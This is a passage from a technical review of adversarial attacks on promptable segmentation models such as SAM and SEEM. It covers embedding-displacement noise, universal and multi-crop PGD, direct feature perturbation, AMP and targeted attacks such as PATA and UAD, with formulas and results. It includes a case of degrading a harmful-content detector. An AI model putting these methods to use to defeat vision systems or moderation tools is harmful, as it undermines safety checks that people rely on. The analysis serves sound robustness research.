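The ADE20K table covers single clicks on one version of SAM. For every other way of prompting SAM, Croce and Hein show example images from SA-1B and describe what happened, without giving scores or failure rates.

In segment-everything mode, SAM places a grid of clicks over the picture and tries to outline every object. Noise at 1/255 already changed the segmentation of most of the pictures shown, leaving large areas without any mask. Some big, evenly coloured areas kept their correct outlines at this noise level but lost them at higher ones.

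In this mode, SAM filters its masks before showing them, so an area can be blank even if SAM drew a mask there. When Meta built SA-1B, it discarded masks with an estimated quality below 88% and masks that changed noticeably under a slightly different score threshold. Noise that leaves a mask roughly in place but lowers its estimated quality could therefore also produce a blank.

Croce and Hein placed clicks at random points inside and outside annotated objects. They tested one click inside, three inside, two inside with two outside, and four inside with four outside. The mask usually missed the object, and extra clicks generally did not correct the mask, especially at 8/255. This suggests that the failure is not due only to the ambiguity of a single click, which extra clicks resolve on clean images.

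Box prompts failed in several ways. Some masks were nearly empty, some covered everything in the box except the object, and others extended past the edge of the box. When the box enclosed the entire image, however, the noise never fully erased the mask that SAM produces on a clean image, which marks the background.

A box gives the decoder more information about an object's position and size than a click does, so box prompts might partly compensate for a damaged embedding. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports that feature-space attacks weaken when prompts carry more information, but its experiments do not include Croce and Hein's method. The 2023 examples don't settle the question either, because they include click scores but no box scores.

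Universal noise at 8/255 also disrupted segment-everything mode, both on the 100 SA-1B images used to compute it and on new ones. Croce and Hein ran 500 PGD iterations (5,000 gradient computations) and resized a 1,024×1,024 pattern to fit each image. In most images, nearly all the masks disappeared. In others, SAM drew many tiny masks that matched no object. A pattern computed from a different set of 100 images had much the same effect. At 4/255, the damage was milder but still visible.

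### Cropping the image

The attack relies on SAM using one embedding for all prompts, but SAM's mask generator has an optional setting that produces several. It cuts the image into overlapping crops, segments each one separately and merges the results. Meta used this technique for SA-1B to get better masks of small objects, processing the full image plus 20 crops from 2×2 and 4×4 grids. The encoder embeds the full image and each crop on its own, so SAM works from 21 embeddings instead of one.

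Croce and Hein ran the multi-crop generator on images attacked with the standard method. It sometimes recovered several objects, especially small ones. They suggest that the noise pixels across the whole picture jointly distort the embedding, so a crop that contains only some of them is less affected. Magnification probably also matters, because SAM enlarges each crop to fill the encoder's input, which spreads the same noise over more patches and changes how it lines up with them. The merging step may also help, because Meta's settings give priority to the mask from the most zoomed-in crop where masks from different crops overlap. A good mask from a crop can therefore replace a faulty one from the full picture.

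Their response is multi-crop PGD, which includes cropping in the optimisation. If c is a randomly chosen crop, the attack tries to make

‖φ(c(x + δ)) − φ(c(x))‖₂²

large on average. At each of 100 iterations, it uses a random rectangle with probability 0.8 and the full picture otherwise. The rectangle's width and height each vary independently between 30% and 90% of the picture's. Only the pixels inside the rectangle change in that step, by ε/8. As with universal noise, the objective varies from step to step, so Croce and Hein use PGD instead of APGD.

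Multi-crop PGD did more damage than the standard attack when SAM used crops, and slightly less when it did not. In both settings, SAM returned many very small masks. The slightly weaker result without crops is consistent with how the method divides its 100 steps. A random rectangle covers 36% of the picture on average, so a typical pixel changes in only about half of the steps, and only about 20 steps target the full-picture embedding.

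Cropping thus gives some protection, but an attacker who expects it can regain much of the lost effect without much extra effort. It also requires many more passes through SAM's most compute-intensive component. This evidence, too, consists of example pictures.

### SEEM

To test whether the approach works beyond SAM, Croce and Hein attacked SEEM, which *Segment Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Zou, Yang et al., 2023) introduced in the same month as SAM. Like SAM, SEEM runs its image encoder once and combines the result with prompts in a lightweight decoder. Unlike SAM, it names what it segments, and it can label every region of a picture without a prompt. It accepts prompts in the form of text, clicks, boxes, scribbles or a region of another picture.

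SEEM could be more vulnerable than SAM when the user prompts it with clicks or boxes. SAM encodes a click from its coordinates, which pixel noise can't change. SEEM builds the prompt by sampling feature vectors from the image at the place the user marked, so an attack on the image features also corrupts the prompt. Croce and Hein did not test this, since they ran SEEM only without prompts and with text prompts, which pass through a separate encoder and stay intact.

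Segment (Almost) Nothing used the same objective and 100 APGD steps against two versions of SEEM's encoder, the smaller Focal-T and the larger Focal-L. On images from ADE20K and SA-1B, noise of 1/255 was enough to change the classes that SEEM assigned. Some of the original shapes were still recognisable at that budget but vanished at higher ones. In tests with text prompts on Focal-L, the same small budget noticeably damaged the masks for all the class names shown, for both large and small objects. These results are again pictures without scores. Because SEEM's encoder differs from SAM's, they make it plausible that the weakness comes from sharing one set of image features across prompts.

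The attack works on both SAM and SEEM when computed separately for each, but noise computed on SAM transfers poorly to SEEM. Croce and Hein added universal noise computed on SAM at 8/255 to SEEM's input images. SEEM's predictions mostly stayed stable, particularly with Focal-L, and their quality fell mildly at most. They attribute this to the differences between the two encoders. The noise maximises displacement in SAM's feature space, and the objective does not encourage it to move another model's features.

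This test of transfer was limited because it used only universal noise, which is weaker than image-specific noise on SAM itself, and none of the known techniques for improving transfer. The result still counts against a use that Croce and Hein propose, in which people add a ready-made pattern to photographs they share online so that segmentation models can't process them automatically. Someone who publishes a photograph usually can't know which model others will run on it.

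### The missing comparison with mask-targeted attacks

Croce and Hein show that moving the embedding damages masks for prompts the attacker never considered. They ran no mask-targeted attack, so their results don't show whether moving the embedding does more damage than a mask-targeted attack with the same budget.

Numbers from other papers can't fill this gap. At 1/255, Qiao and colleagues' attack on a known click left an mIoU of 17% on ViT-H, almost the same as the 16.71% in the ADE20K table. But they compared the attacked mask with SAM's clean prediction, so their score started at 100%, while Croce and Hein's started at 59.86%. As a share of the clean score, the embedding attack left 28% and the mask attack 17%. The mask attack was also given the click, while the embedding attack had 100 adaptive steps against the mask attack's 20 ordinary ones. These differences leave open whether either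 objective is better. For universal noise, DarkSAM reports much lower scores, but it used a smaller encoder, different images and a budget of 10/255.

A fair test would give both attacks the same images, budget, optimiser and number of encoder passes. The mask-targeted attack would average its loss over a grid of clicks, as S-RA does, and both attacks would be evaluated on other clicks and boxes. Zhang and colleagues trained a mask-targeted attack on 400 clicks and reached an mIoU of 0.097 on unseen clicks, which is the strongest reason to expect a close result.

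The paper also leaves open whether squared distance is the best measure of displacement. Croce and Hein tried no other loss and did not report how closely the distance tracked the fall in mIoU from image to image. Lu and colleagues later found that attacks with a target embedding did better than the untargeted feature attacks they tested, which did not include Croce and Hein's. However, Wang and colleagues, also in later work, used a normalised version of the same distance in their attack on SAM 3, and removing it weakened the attack more than removing any other part.

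### When another model does the recognising

Many systems use SAM for one step and other models for the rest. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He et al., 2025) tests the embedding attack on one such system, which finds and locates harmful content in images. SAM divides the image into regions. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, then judges how much each region contributes to the harm by examining copies of the image with that region blacked out. The system combines these judgements into a map of the harmful elements.

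Hang and colleagues computed noise that pushed SAM's embedding away from its original value, then ran the whole system on the perturbed pictures. The noise made the system much worse at separating harmful elements from their surroundings, because SAM's masks tended to blend them into the background. It had far less effect on whether the system recognised that those elements were there. The vision-language model has its own image encoder, which the noise was not made for, so the smaller effect on recognition fits the weak transfer from SAM to SEEM. Hang and colleagues add that blacking out and resizing parts of the picture disturbs the noise before it reaches the vision-language model.

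They call the system robust mainly because of its recognition scores, but those scores don't require accurate outlines. The system gets credit for an element if its map covers at least half of that element's area, even if the mask also covers part of the background. That may be enough for a moderator who only needs to know whether to review a picture. A tool that automatically blurs the harmful parts, however, depends on the outlines, which the attack damages.

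## Changing the features directly, without changing the pixels

Croce and Hein's noise has to pass through SAM's encoder before it can disturb the features. Perturbing the features directly skips that step and takes much less computation than pixel noise, but few attackers can do it. Researchers have found it more useful for studying and training segmentation models.

### Computing the change

Write z = φ(x) for the embedding of the clean picture and L for a loss that rises as the mask gets worse. The attacker runs the decoder on z with a prompt P, computes L from the resulting mask and backpropagates as far as z. The gradient, v = ∇L with respect to z, shows how strongly each of the 64×64×256 numbers in the embedding affects the loss. A single step with budget ε′ then adds

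η = ε′ · v / ‖v‖₂ or η = ε′ · sign(v)

The left-hand version suits a limit on the ℓ2 norm, and the right-hand version suits a limit on the change to any single number. An attacker who takes several steps recomputes v at each step and projects η back within the budget, as in PGD but without clipping to a valid range.

The same procedure works inside the encoder. If φ₁ is the layers before the chosen point and φ₂ is the layers after it, the mask becomes g(φ₂(φ₁(x) + η), P). The gradient has to pass back through φ₂ as well as the decoder, so each step takes more computation the earlier the attacker adds η. A cruder way to change the features is to set whole channels to zero.

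SAM reuses the image embedding across prompts, so a change v to the embedding also affects later prompts. If the attacker computes v from only one prompt, it can overfit to that prompt, as mask-targeted pixel noise can. Averaging the loss over many prompts avoids this.

The damage η does depends on its direction as well as its size. As with pixels, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. The most effective change shifts a weighted sum of the 256 numbers at one position about 16 times as far as a typical random change of the same ℓ2 length. For a weighted sum of the whole embedding, the factor would be about 1,000. A random change of equal size is therefore a useful control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses such a control on a different vision model to measure how much of an intervention's effect would result from any perturbation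 of the same size at the same place.

### Who could make the change

A direct perturbation requires control of the running model, or access to a place where the features sit outside it.

*Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023) computed all of SAM's image embeddings in advance and saved them as files, because it tested the model with several prompting strategies. This made testing n strategies nearly n times as efficient. Anyone who could edit one of those files could affect every later mask for that image.

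Features may also travel over a network. *SAMEdge* (2024) describes a system in which a local device runs the early layers of SAM's encoder and sends the intermediate features to a cloud server, which finishes the computation and returns the embedding. In *FloodReasonBench*, Bhattacharjya, Jung and colleagues (2026) test a similar split for drones and robots that respond to floods. An attacker who controlled the connection could alter the features without changing the image or the model's weights. Both papers are about efficiency, and neither tests an attack.

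Even in these systems, an attacker would have little reason to keep the change small. Pixel budgets exist mainly to hide a perturbation from people, and people don't look at features. An attacker who can edit a stored embedding can overwrite it with zeros or replace it with another image's embedding. An ordinary cryptographic integrity check on the file or message would detect even the smallest change, so limiting the perturbation would help mainly against a monitor that flags unusual feature values. The same applies to the features of earlier frames that SAM 2 keeps in its memory.

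Direct perturbation is more convincing as a diagnostic. The damage from pixel noise depends on how far the noise moves the features and how badly the decoder reacts. Changing the embedding directly isolates the decoder's reaction. If small feature changes ruin two models' masks but pixel noise ruins only one model's, the difference probably lies in their encoders.

The diagnosis can still be wrong, because η may produce features that no image would. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* points to a similar problem in interpretability research, where editing features can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway instead of the one under study.

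### Adversarial Mask Perturbation

The most detailed example on SAM is Adversarial Mask Perturbation (AMP), which Kim and Hwang published in July 2026. They needed many pairs of faulty and correct masks to train Phoenix, a model that repairs the faulty masks other segmentation models produce. AMP starts from a correct mask and makes SAM's decoder produce a faulty version of it.

AMP, which Kim and Hwang call an embedding attack, leaves the image embedding unchanged. They derive clicks and a box from the correct mask, convert these into the usual prompt vectors, and place additional vectors of 256 numbers each beside the prompt vectors. The attack changes only the additional vectors, not the decoder's weights, and these vectors influence the mask through the decoder's attention layers.

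The additional vectors start as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker, in this case the person preparing the training data, picks a target IoU, τ, and a guidance mask that sets the kind of error. A guidance mask of all ones makes the mask spread beyond the object, and one of all zeros makes it shrink. The inverse of the correct mask produces both kinds of error. The algorithm then works as follows:

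1. Run the decoder and measure the IoU between its mask and the correct one.
2. If the IoU is still τ + 0.05 or more, save the vectors and move every number in them by α = 0.01, in the direction that brings the mask closer to the guidance mask. Then return to step 1, for up to ten rounds.
3. Once the IoU is below τ + 0.05, accept the mask if its IoU is at least τ.
4. If the IoU has dropped below τ, go back to the saved vectors, divide α by ten and continue from there.

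Suppose that τ is 0.60 and successive steps give IoUs of 0.90, 0.78 and 0.52. The last step went too far, so the algorithm returns to the vectors that gave 0.78 and approaches the range from 0.60 to 0.65 in steps of 0.001. The published description and pseudocode differ on what happens if ten rounds are not enough. In the description, the algorithm shrinks the step and starts again, which would only slow it down further. In the pseudocode, it accepts the mask even though the IoU is above the range.

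Each step uses FGSM's sign update. AMP sets the amount of damage in advance and puts no limit on the size of the vectors, whereas an ordinary attack limits the size of the perturbation and measures the damage. During training, Kim and Hwang draw τ at random between 0.3 and 0.9, so Phoenix learns from masks that range from slightly wrong to badly broken.

The perturbations are small. AMP needs 4.6 steps on average, which move each number by at most about 0.05, half the standard deviation of the random starting values. Kim and Hwang do not report how much the random vectors damage the mask before the first step, so the share of the damage that comes from the gradient is unknown.

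AMP is fast because it runs the encoder only once per image. Each step uses only the 4-million-parameter decoder. On a V100 GPU, a step takes about 6 milliseconds and a faulty mask takes about 27 milliseconds. Kim and Hwang measured the ViT-H encoder at 3.5 images per second, or nearly 290 milliseconds per image. At that speed, the encoder's forward passes for ten steps of pixel noise would take almost three seconds, not counting backpropagation.

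AMP needs a new perturbation for every mask, and each new prompt starts from the original embedding. It shows that SAM's decoder is easy to mislead, but it doesn't test whether one corrupted embedding can spoil the masks for many prompts.

### Where the masks break

To find out where AMP's errors fall, Kim and Hwang computed maps of edges and texture for images in LVIS, a dataset of finely annotated objects. For each mask, they correlated these maps with the location of the errors. The correlation is positive when the errors lie mostly on edges and textured areas, and negative when they lie mostly in uniform areas.

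The correlations ranged from −0.6 to 0.8 for AMP, but only from −0.2 to 0.3 for morphological noise, the usual method, which grows or shrinks the correct mask without using the image. AMP's errors therefore depend much more on the content of the image, though in some masks they spread across plain areas instead of following outlines.

Kim and Hwang attribute the pattern to the decoder's uncertainty, arguing that gradients are larger where the decoder is less sure. They present this as an extension of earlier theory with empirical support, not as a proof. The loss they use gives a simpler reason to expect the pattern. Dice loss normally works on probabilities, and its gradient with respect to a position's score contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the position belongs to the object. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but less than 0.007 at a score of 5, where p is about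 0.993. Uncertain positions therefore have far more influence on each step. They also need the smallest change in score to switch between object and background. These positions often lie along an object's outline, but a plain area can also be uncertain if it is unclear which object it belongs to.

### Better training data, but not necessarily realistic errors

AMP's faulty masks are good data for training a model to correct masks. Kim and Hwang tested Phoenix on poor masks from a model trained with full annotations for 1% of its images and single points for the rest. These masks' average precision (AP), a score that rewards finding objects and outlining them accurately, was 12.6%. Phoenix raised it to 23.8% when trained on morphological noise and to 28.7% when trained on AMP's masks. Most of the improvement came from having a mask-correcting model at all, and using adversarial instead of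 morphological noise added about five percentage points. An equal mix of the two kinds of noise gave 26.1%.

AMP also improved SegRefiner, an earlier mask-correcting model with a different design. When Kim and Hwang replaced SegRefiner's morphological training noise with noise from AMP, its IoU rose from 58.7% to 71.8% on masks of objects with fine detail, such as bicycle spokes.

These gains measure how useful AMP's errors are for training, and realism is only one possible reason the errors help. Kim and Hwang take the gains as evidence that the errors are realistic, since noise that resembles real errors should teach a model to correct them. But Phoenix also did better with AMP's masks than with real faulty masks from two other segmentation models, which Kim and Hwang attribute to the greater variety of AMP's errors and to control over their severity.

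### Does depth matter?

No published experiment appears to have injected adversarial changes into SAM's encoder at several depths and compared the damage. The closest test on a SAM-type encoder comes from Bhattacharjya and colleagues, who studied compression instead of attacks. In each test, they inserted a small network after one of the 12 blocks in MobileSAM's encoder. The network compressed the features to a tenth of their size and rebuilt them imperfectly, and the remaining blocks processed the result.

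Accuracy depended strongly on which block they chose, but much less so after they retrained later parts of the system to work with the rebuilt features. However, they measured accuracy on general images before the retraining and on flood scenes afterwards, so the change of dataset may explain some of the difference. The size of the compression error also varies between blocks, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of depth.

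They also list results for SAM's original encoder, with the features compressed at one early layer. After retraining, average IoU was 84.2% without compression and 81.5% with features compressed to a twentieth of their size. Evidently the model can learn to tolerate heavy distortion of its early features. But an adversary would look for the distortions it tolerates least, and compression results are weak evidence about those.

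*f-BRS* (Sofiiuk, Petrov and colleagues, 2020) changes features to improve masks in an interactive segmentation network that predates SAM. When a user's click contradicts the predicted mask, the method adjusts intermediate features until the mask agrees with all the clicks. A direct feature attack uses the same kind of optimisation to make the mask worse.

According to Sofiiuk and colleagues, freely adjusting the features in the last layers would not work. Each feature affects only a small area of the mask, so the optimiser could satisfy the clicks by correcting a few spots around them. They instead give each channel one scaling factor and one offset, which apply across the whole image. The table shows the average number of clicks needed to reach an IoU of 90% on two datasets, Berkeley and DAVIS, and the computing time per click on Berkeley.

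| Where the method makes its adjustment | Berkeley | DAVIS | Seconds per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.18 | 8.18 | 0.09 |
| Input image | 4.08 | 7.58 | 1.12 |
| After the main feature extractor | 4.36 | 7.54 | 0.28 |
| Before the first of two final convolution blocks | 4.34 | 7.81 | 0.13 |
| Before the second of these blocks | 4.91 | 7.91 | 0.14 |

Adjusting the features after the main extractor worked about as well as adjusting the pixels and took a quarter of the computation. The adjustment closest to the output lost most of the benefit on Berkeley. If attacks follow the same pattern, changes near the output would take little computation but have limited reach. However, SAM's decoder differs from this network because its attention layers can spread a local change across the grid. Only the final scoring step treats each position separately.

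Depth also matters when an attacker uses pixel noise to move features. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) computed universal noise for image classifiers by maximising the movement of features in a chosen hidden layer. On the classifier VGG-19, noise computed for an early layer changed 60% of predictions, while noise for three deeper layers changed 33%, 50% and 52%. Yet their measure of feature movement per unit of pixel change rose from 785 at the early layer to 3,064 at the deepest of the four. The layers differ in size and scale, so these distances are not strictly comparable, but they do show that the layer whose features move furthest is not necessarily the best one to attack.

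### Why pixel and feature budgets can't be equated

It is tempting to compare a pixel attack with a direct feature perturbation of "equal strength" and see which does more damage. But no fixed rate converts one budget into the other. For a small pixel change δ,

φ(x + δ) − φ(x) ≈ Jδ

where J is the encoder's Jacobian. Khrulkov and Oseledets use the same approximation for the hidden layers of classifiers. A direct perturbation can add any η within its budget, whereas pixel noise can only produce changes of the form Jδ.

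As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the decoder computes one mask score, or logit, from four features z = (1, −0.5, 2, 0.5) with weights w = (1, −1, 1, 1). The logit is w·z = 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4, so the position belongs to the mask. To remove the position from the mask, the attacker has to lower the logit to 0.

An attacker who can change the features directly lowers the logit most efficiently by moving them in the direction opposite to w. Since w has length 2, a change of length 2 lowers the logit by 2 × 2 = 4. If the attacker can instead change only one pixel, and raising its value by 1 moves the features by (20, 0, 10, −10), then that raises the logit by 20 + 0 + 10 − 10 = 20. To get the same drop of 4, the attacker has to lower the pixel by 0.2.

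| | Direct change | Through the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the features | (−1, 1, −1, −1) | (−4, 0, −2, 2) |
| ℓ2 size of that change | 2.00 | 4.90 |
| New features | (0, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (−3, −0.5, 0, 2.5) |
| New logit | 0 | 0 |

Both attacks have the same effect on the mask, but the pixel change moves the features almost two and a half times as far. Much of that movement doesn't help lower the logit, and the change to the fourth feature even raises it, so the other changes have to compensate. The direct attack moves the features less because it has more freedom in how it changes them, so the shorter distance doesn't show that it is more efficient.

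On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel change of 0.2 is 51/255, well above the usual budget of 8/255. Within that budget, changing this pixel can lower the logit only to about 3.4. Changing seven pixels with the same effect could bring it below 0.

The comparison between changing the features and changing the pixel depends on the prompt. Another prompt, with weights (0, −1, 0, 0), has a logit of 0.5, and a direct feature change of length 0.5 brings it to 0. No change to the pixel can move this logit, because the pixel has no effect on the second feature.

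The general rule follows from the same reasoning. A direct change of ℓ2 size r can lower a score w·z by at most r‖w‖₂. Pixel noise with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower it, to first order, by at most ε‖Jᵀw‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The two budgets allow equal damage when

r = ε · ‖Jᵀw‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

J depends on the image and the encoder, and w depends on the prompt, so a value of r that matches 8/255 for one click on one photograph will generally be too large or too small for another.

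Some feature changes also cannot come from any image, because the layer normalisation at the end of SAM's encoder fixes the mean and variance of each position's vector before the learned scaling. A direct perturbation can double the length of this normalised vector or raise all its entries by the same amount, but no change to the pixels can do either. This constraint excludes only two of the 256 directions at each position. The remaining directions may still differ greatly in how much pixel noise they require.

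Security researchers call this general difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) explains that an attacker who has found harmful feature values may have no direct way to construct a real object with those values. The paper deals with the hardest case, in which the attacker can't compute gradients through the feature extraction step. An attacker can compute gradients through SAM's encoder. Croce and Hein's results at 1/255 show that pixel noise can produce many harmful features, but it isn't guaranteed to produce the particular η that a direct attack has chosen.

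### Turning altered features back into a picture

An attacker can also choose a feature change and then build an image that approximately produces it. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) do this for image classifiers in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, reasoning that attackers have no direct access to a model's features. Their attack produces an ordinary image file, so using it requires no access to the running model.

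They take features from the first part of VGG-19 and compute the mean μ and standard deviation of each channel. In research on style transfer, these statistics represent an image's style, such as its colours and the sharpness of its outlines, while the pattern within the channel represents its content. The attack replaces each value B in a channel with

e^a · (B − μ) + e^b · μ

The attack chooses a and b separately for each channel, within ±ln 1.5. This multiplies the channel's standard deviation and mean by factors between about 0.67 and 1.5 but keeps the pattern of high and low values. A separately trained decoder, unrelated to SAM's mask decoder, then turns the altered features into a picture. The attacker adjusts a and b by gradient descent until the target classifier misclassifies the picture, while a second loss keeps the picture's features close to the intended ones.

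The attacked images can look natural. People given three seconds to pick the more realistic of an original and an attacked image chose the attacked one 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The attack cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier trained to resist pixel attacks from 51.25% to 1.25%, while PGD cut it to 12.50%. That training had prepared the classifier for small pixel changes, but this attack makes large ones. The largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for PGD.

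Much of the pixel change comes from the decoder rather than the attack. When Xu and colleagues passed images through their decoder without altering the features, the ℓ2 distance from the original was already 44.67, compared with 54.89 for the full attack. Accuracy on these reconstructed images was 54.00%, slightly higher than on the originals. The classifier failed only when the much smaller adversarial change was added.

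Xu and colleagues also report that their attack moves the features about as far as PGD does, with ℓ2 distances of 236 and 227 respectively. These distances don't put the two attacks on a common scale, because Xu and colleagues first subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which cancels the shifts their attack introduces. The unaltered reconstructions already score 214 on this measure, so most of the 236 probably reflects the decoder's imperfect reconstruction.

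## Unsegment Anything: pushing the embedding towards a chosen target

Perturbing the embedding directly can create features that no picture would produce. An attacker who perturbs the pixels instead can avoid this by choosing a real picture as the target and adjusting the noise until SAM's embedding of the attacked image resembles the embedding of that picture. Papers call this a targeted attack, in contrast to Croce and Hein's untargeted attack, which doesn't push the embedding towards a chosen target.

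Choosing a target for the embedding may help most when the noise has to work on a model the attacker does not have, as is also the case for people who want to protect their photographs.

### Borrowing another picture's embedding

The encoder-only attack by Zheng and colleagues, which they call the prompt-agnostic target attack (PATA), pulls the embedding towards that of a target picture xₜ by solving

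minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(xₜ)‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Each step again has the form Jᵀv, where v is now φ(xₜ) − φ(x + δ), the remaining difference from the target embedding. This difference is nonzero at the start, so the attack needs no random starting point.

The target also gives the attacker a guarantee that an untargeted attack lacks. With K_P again the most that the mask scores for prompt P can change per unit of embedding movement,

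‖s(x + δ, P) − s(xₜ, P)‖ ≤ K_P · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(xₜ)‖

An embedding very close to the target's must therefore produce nearly the target's masks, whatever the prompt.

The choice of distance measure made little difference. On SAM-B, the version with the ViT-B encoder, squared distance gave the mIoU of 75.71% mentioned earlier, where higher means a stronger attack. Cosine similarity gave 74.52%, and the Huber loss, which is less sensitive to large errors, gave 75.48%. Zheng and colleagues compare PATA with the training of MobileSAM, whose developers kept the decoder fixed and trained a small encoder to reproduce the embeddings of SAM's large one. Both methods match a target embedding, but PATA does so by changing the image's pixels rather than the network's weights.

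### Relative feature strength

PATA transfers much less well. With noise computed on SAM-B, the mIoU with the target's masks was only 26.36% on SAM-L and 22.78% on SAM-H, which use the larger ViT-L and ViT-H encoders. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the borrowed features were too weak to transfer to a different encoder, and devised a way to measure their strength.

They add the attacked picture to an unrelated "competition" picture, run the encoder on the sum, and check which of the two the resulting features resemble more:

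fd = cos(f_adv, f_mix) − cos(f_com, f_mix)

Here f_adv, f_com and f_mix are the features of the attacked picture, the competition picture and the sum of the two pictures. This "feature dominance" is about zero before the attack, when neither picture has an advantage on average, and falls as PATA proceeds. The more closely the attacked picture's features match the target's, the more easily another picture's features dominate them when the two pictures are added.

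PATA+ adds a loss term that rewards higher feature dominance. Averaging this term over many competition images at every step is slow and requires additional images. PATA++ instead uses a new random crop of the attacked image at each step. It raised the transferred scores to 30.92% on SAM-L and 26.58% on SAM-H, slightly above PATA+.

The gain depends on the weight of the extra term. Zheng and colleagues used 0.01. With a weight of 0.1, the scores fell to 14.24% and 13.33%, well below those of plain PATA. They report this comparison on SAM-L and SAM-H, the two models the attacker is supposed to have no access to, so a real attacker could not tune the weight this way.

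Two unrelated masks can overlap by chance, and Zheng and colleagues do not report the overlap before the attack. If an attack that largely failed still scores 13% or 14%, chance may explain about half of plain PATA's score on the larger models.

Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made PATA slightly worse on both larger models, although it often helps noise transfer between classifiers. It also lowered feature dominance, as the theory would predict. Smoothing the gradient over neighbouring pixels helped, and combining it with PATA++ gave the best results, 33.53% and 30.16%. Most of the imitation was still lost when the encoder changed. But an attack that fails to reproduce the target's masks may still ruin the original ones, and Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD) pursues this easier goal.

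### The test on 100 images

Before designing UAD, Lu and colleagues compared two older feature attacks on the first 100 images of SA-1B. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) pushes features away from their original values, and Activation Attack (AA) pulls them towards another image's features. Lu and colleagues computed noise with each method on one segmentation model, then measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features on that model and a second one.

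Both attacks moved the first model's features. AA moved the second model's features by a similar amount, but TAP hardly moved them, even though the two models had similar designs and training data.

Lu and colleagues explain this with the idea of an image manifold, the tiny part of all possible pixel arrangements that natural photographs occupy. An untargeted attack only has to increase a distance, so it can leave the manifold and produce a pattern that is meaningful only in the first encoder's feature space. For the second encoder, the pattern is like random noise, which SAM models tolerate well. A pull towards a real picture gives a direction that is meaningful in both feature spaces. Lu and colleagues argue that image classifiers behave differently because their features separate classes, so almost any movement away from one class brings in features of another.

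The gradients give some reason to believe this. For small δ, the untargeted gradient is roughly proportional to JᵀJδ, so repeated steps amplify the pixel patterns to which this encoder responds most strongly. Another encoder may barely respond to them. The targeted gradient starts as Jᵀ(φ(xₜ) − φ(x)). The second encoder also embeds both pictures, so it has a corresponding displacement. However, Jᵀ still comes from the first encoder, and the resulting noise may not produce that displacement in the second.

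The test shows a difference in transfer but does not establish its cause. It uses one attack of each kind and does not measure whether the attacked images or their features lie near those of natural pictures. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis.

### Making a target by deformation

A random photograph may not be the best target. Its layout might resemble the original's, so even matching its embedding perfectly would leave some masks intact. Its embedding might also be too far from the original's for small noise to bring the two close. UAD therefore makes a target by moving parts of the original image around.

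The first step optimises a flow field, which gives every pixel a direction and distance to move. Interpolation fills in the values when a pixel lands between grid positions, and keeps the whole operation differentiable. Three losses shape the deformed image x̂:

- The deformation loss is the structural similarity between x̂ and x, a score of 1 for identical images. Minimising it changes the layout. With a single flow field, this loss soon reached zero and the deformation stalled, so UAD optimises several fields and joins pieces of their results with fixed masks.
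- The control loss penalises differences between the movements of neighbouring pixels and variation in movement across the field. It keeps recognisable textures and parts of objects within each piece.
- The fidelity loss keeps the target within reach. UAD runs a trial attack towards the current x̂ and measures how far the resulting embedding still is from the embedding of x̂.

The trial attack takes four steps of 2/255, just enough for a pixel to reach the limit of 8/255. UAD repeats it in each of the 40 rounds of deformation. These rounds add about 200 gradient computations to the 40 steps of the final attack, so UAD needs roughly six times as many computations as an attack that targets a fixed image.

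The second step fixes x̂ and computes the noise. With d for one minus cosine similarity, the published objective is

minimise d(φ(x + δ), φ(x̂)) − d(φ(x + δ), φ(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term pulls the embedding towards the deformed image, and the second pushes it away from the original. The published pseudocode contains only the first term, so it is unclear whether the results come from a purely targeted attack or from a mixture of the targeted and untargeted attacks that Lu and colleagues set out to compare.

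### Results on four models

Lu and colleagues computed noise on SAM-B with a budget of 8/255 and tested it on SAM-B, SAM-L, SAM-H and FastSAM, a faster model trained on only 2% of SA-1B. The test covered 1,000 SA-1B images with 98,875 annotated masks. For each mask, they used five random clicks and three boxes of varying size. The table shows mIoU with the annotated masks, in per cent, so lower scores again mean stronger attacks.

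| Attack | What it does | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, many clicks | Lowers mask scores | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 | 38.13 |
| TAP | Pushes features away | 63.49 | 75.12 | 77.36 | 37.67 |
| ILPD, a refinement of TAP | Pushes features away | 63.21 | 75.17 | 77.52 | 37.84 |
| AA | Pulls towards an image | 61.06 | 70.70 | 72.87 | 32.64 |
| PATA | Pulls towards an image | 61.36 | 70.81 | 73.07 | 32.74 |
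| PATA++ | Pulls towards an image | 61.54 | 71.02 | 73.16 | 32.85 |
| UAD | Pulls towards a deformed copy | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |

The three attacks that pull the embedding towards another image beat the two that push it away by about two points on SAM-B and by four to five points on the other models. This agrees with the 100-image test, although the difference in masks is less dramatic than the difference in features. Using a target made by deformation added another ten points on SAM-B and about four on each of the other models.

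As Lu and colleagues describe it, PATA in this table already includes the feature-dominance term, so it corresponds to what Zheng and colleagues call PATA+. Neither this version nor PATA++ improved on AA, which has no such term. Stronger features may help an attack reproduce a target's masks on another model without helping it destroy the original masks.

Lu and colleagues give no scores for clean images, so it is hard to judge how much damage the attack did. In the DarkSAM experiments, SAM with the same small encoder scored 77% with click prompts and 89% with box prompts on clean SA-1B images. If the clean average here was around 80%, UAD removed nearly 30 points on SAM-B but perhaps little more than ten on SAM-H. On SAM-H, IoU was below 50% for only 23.42% of the masks and below 10% for 10.23%.

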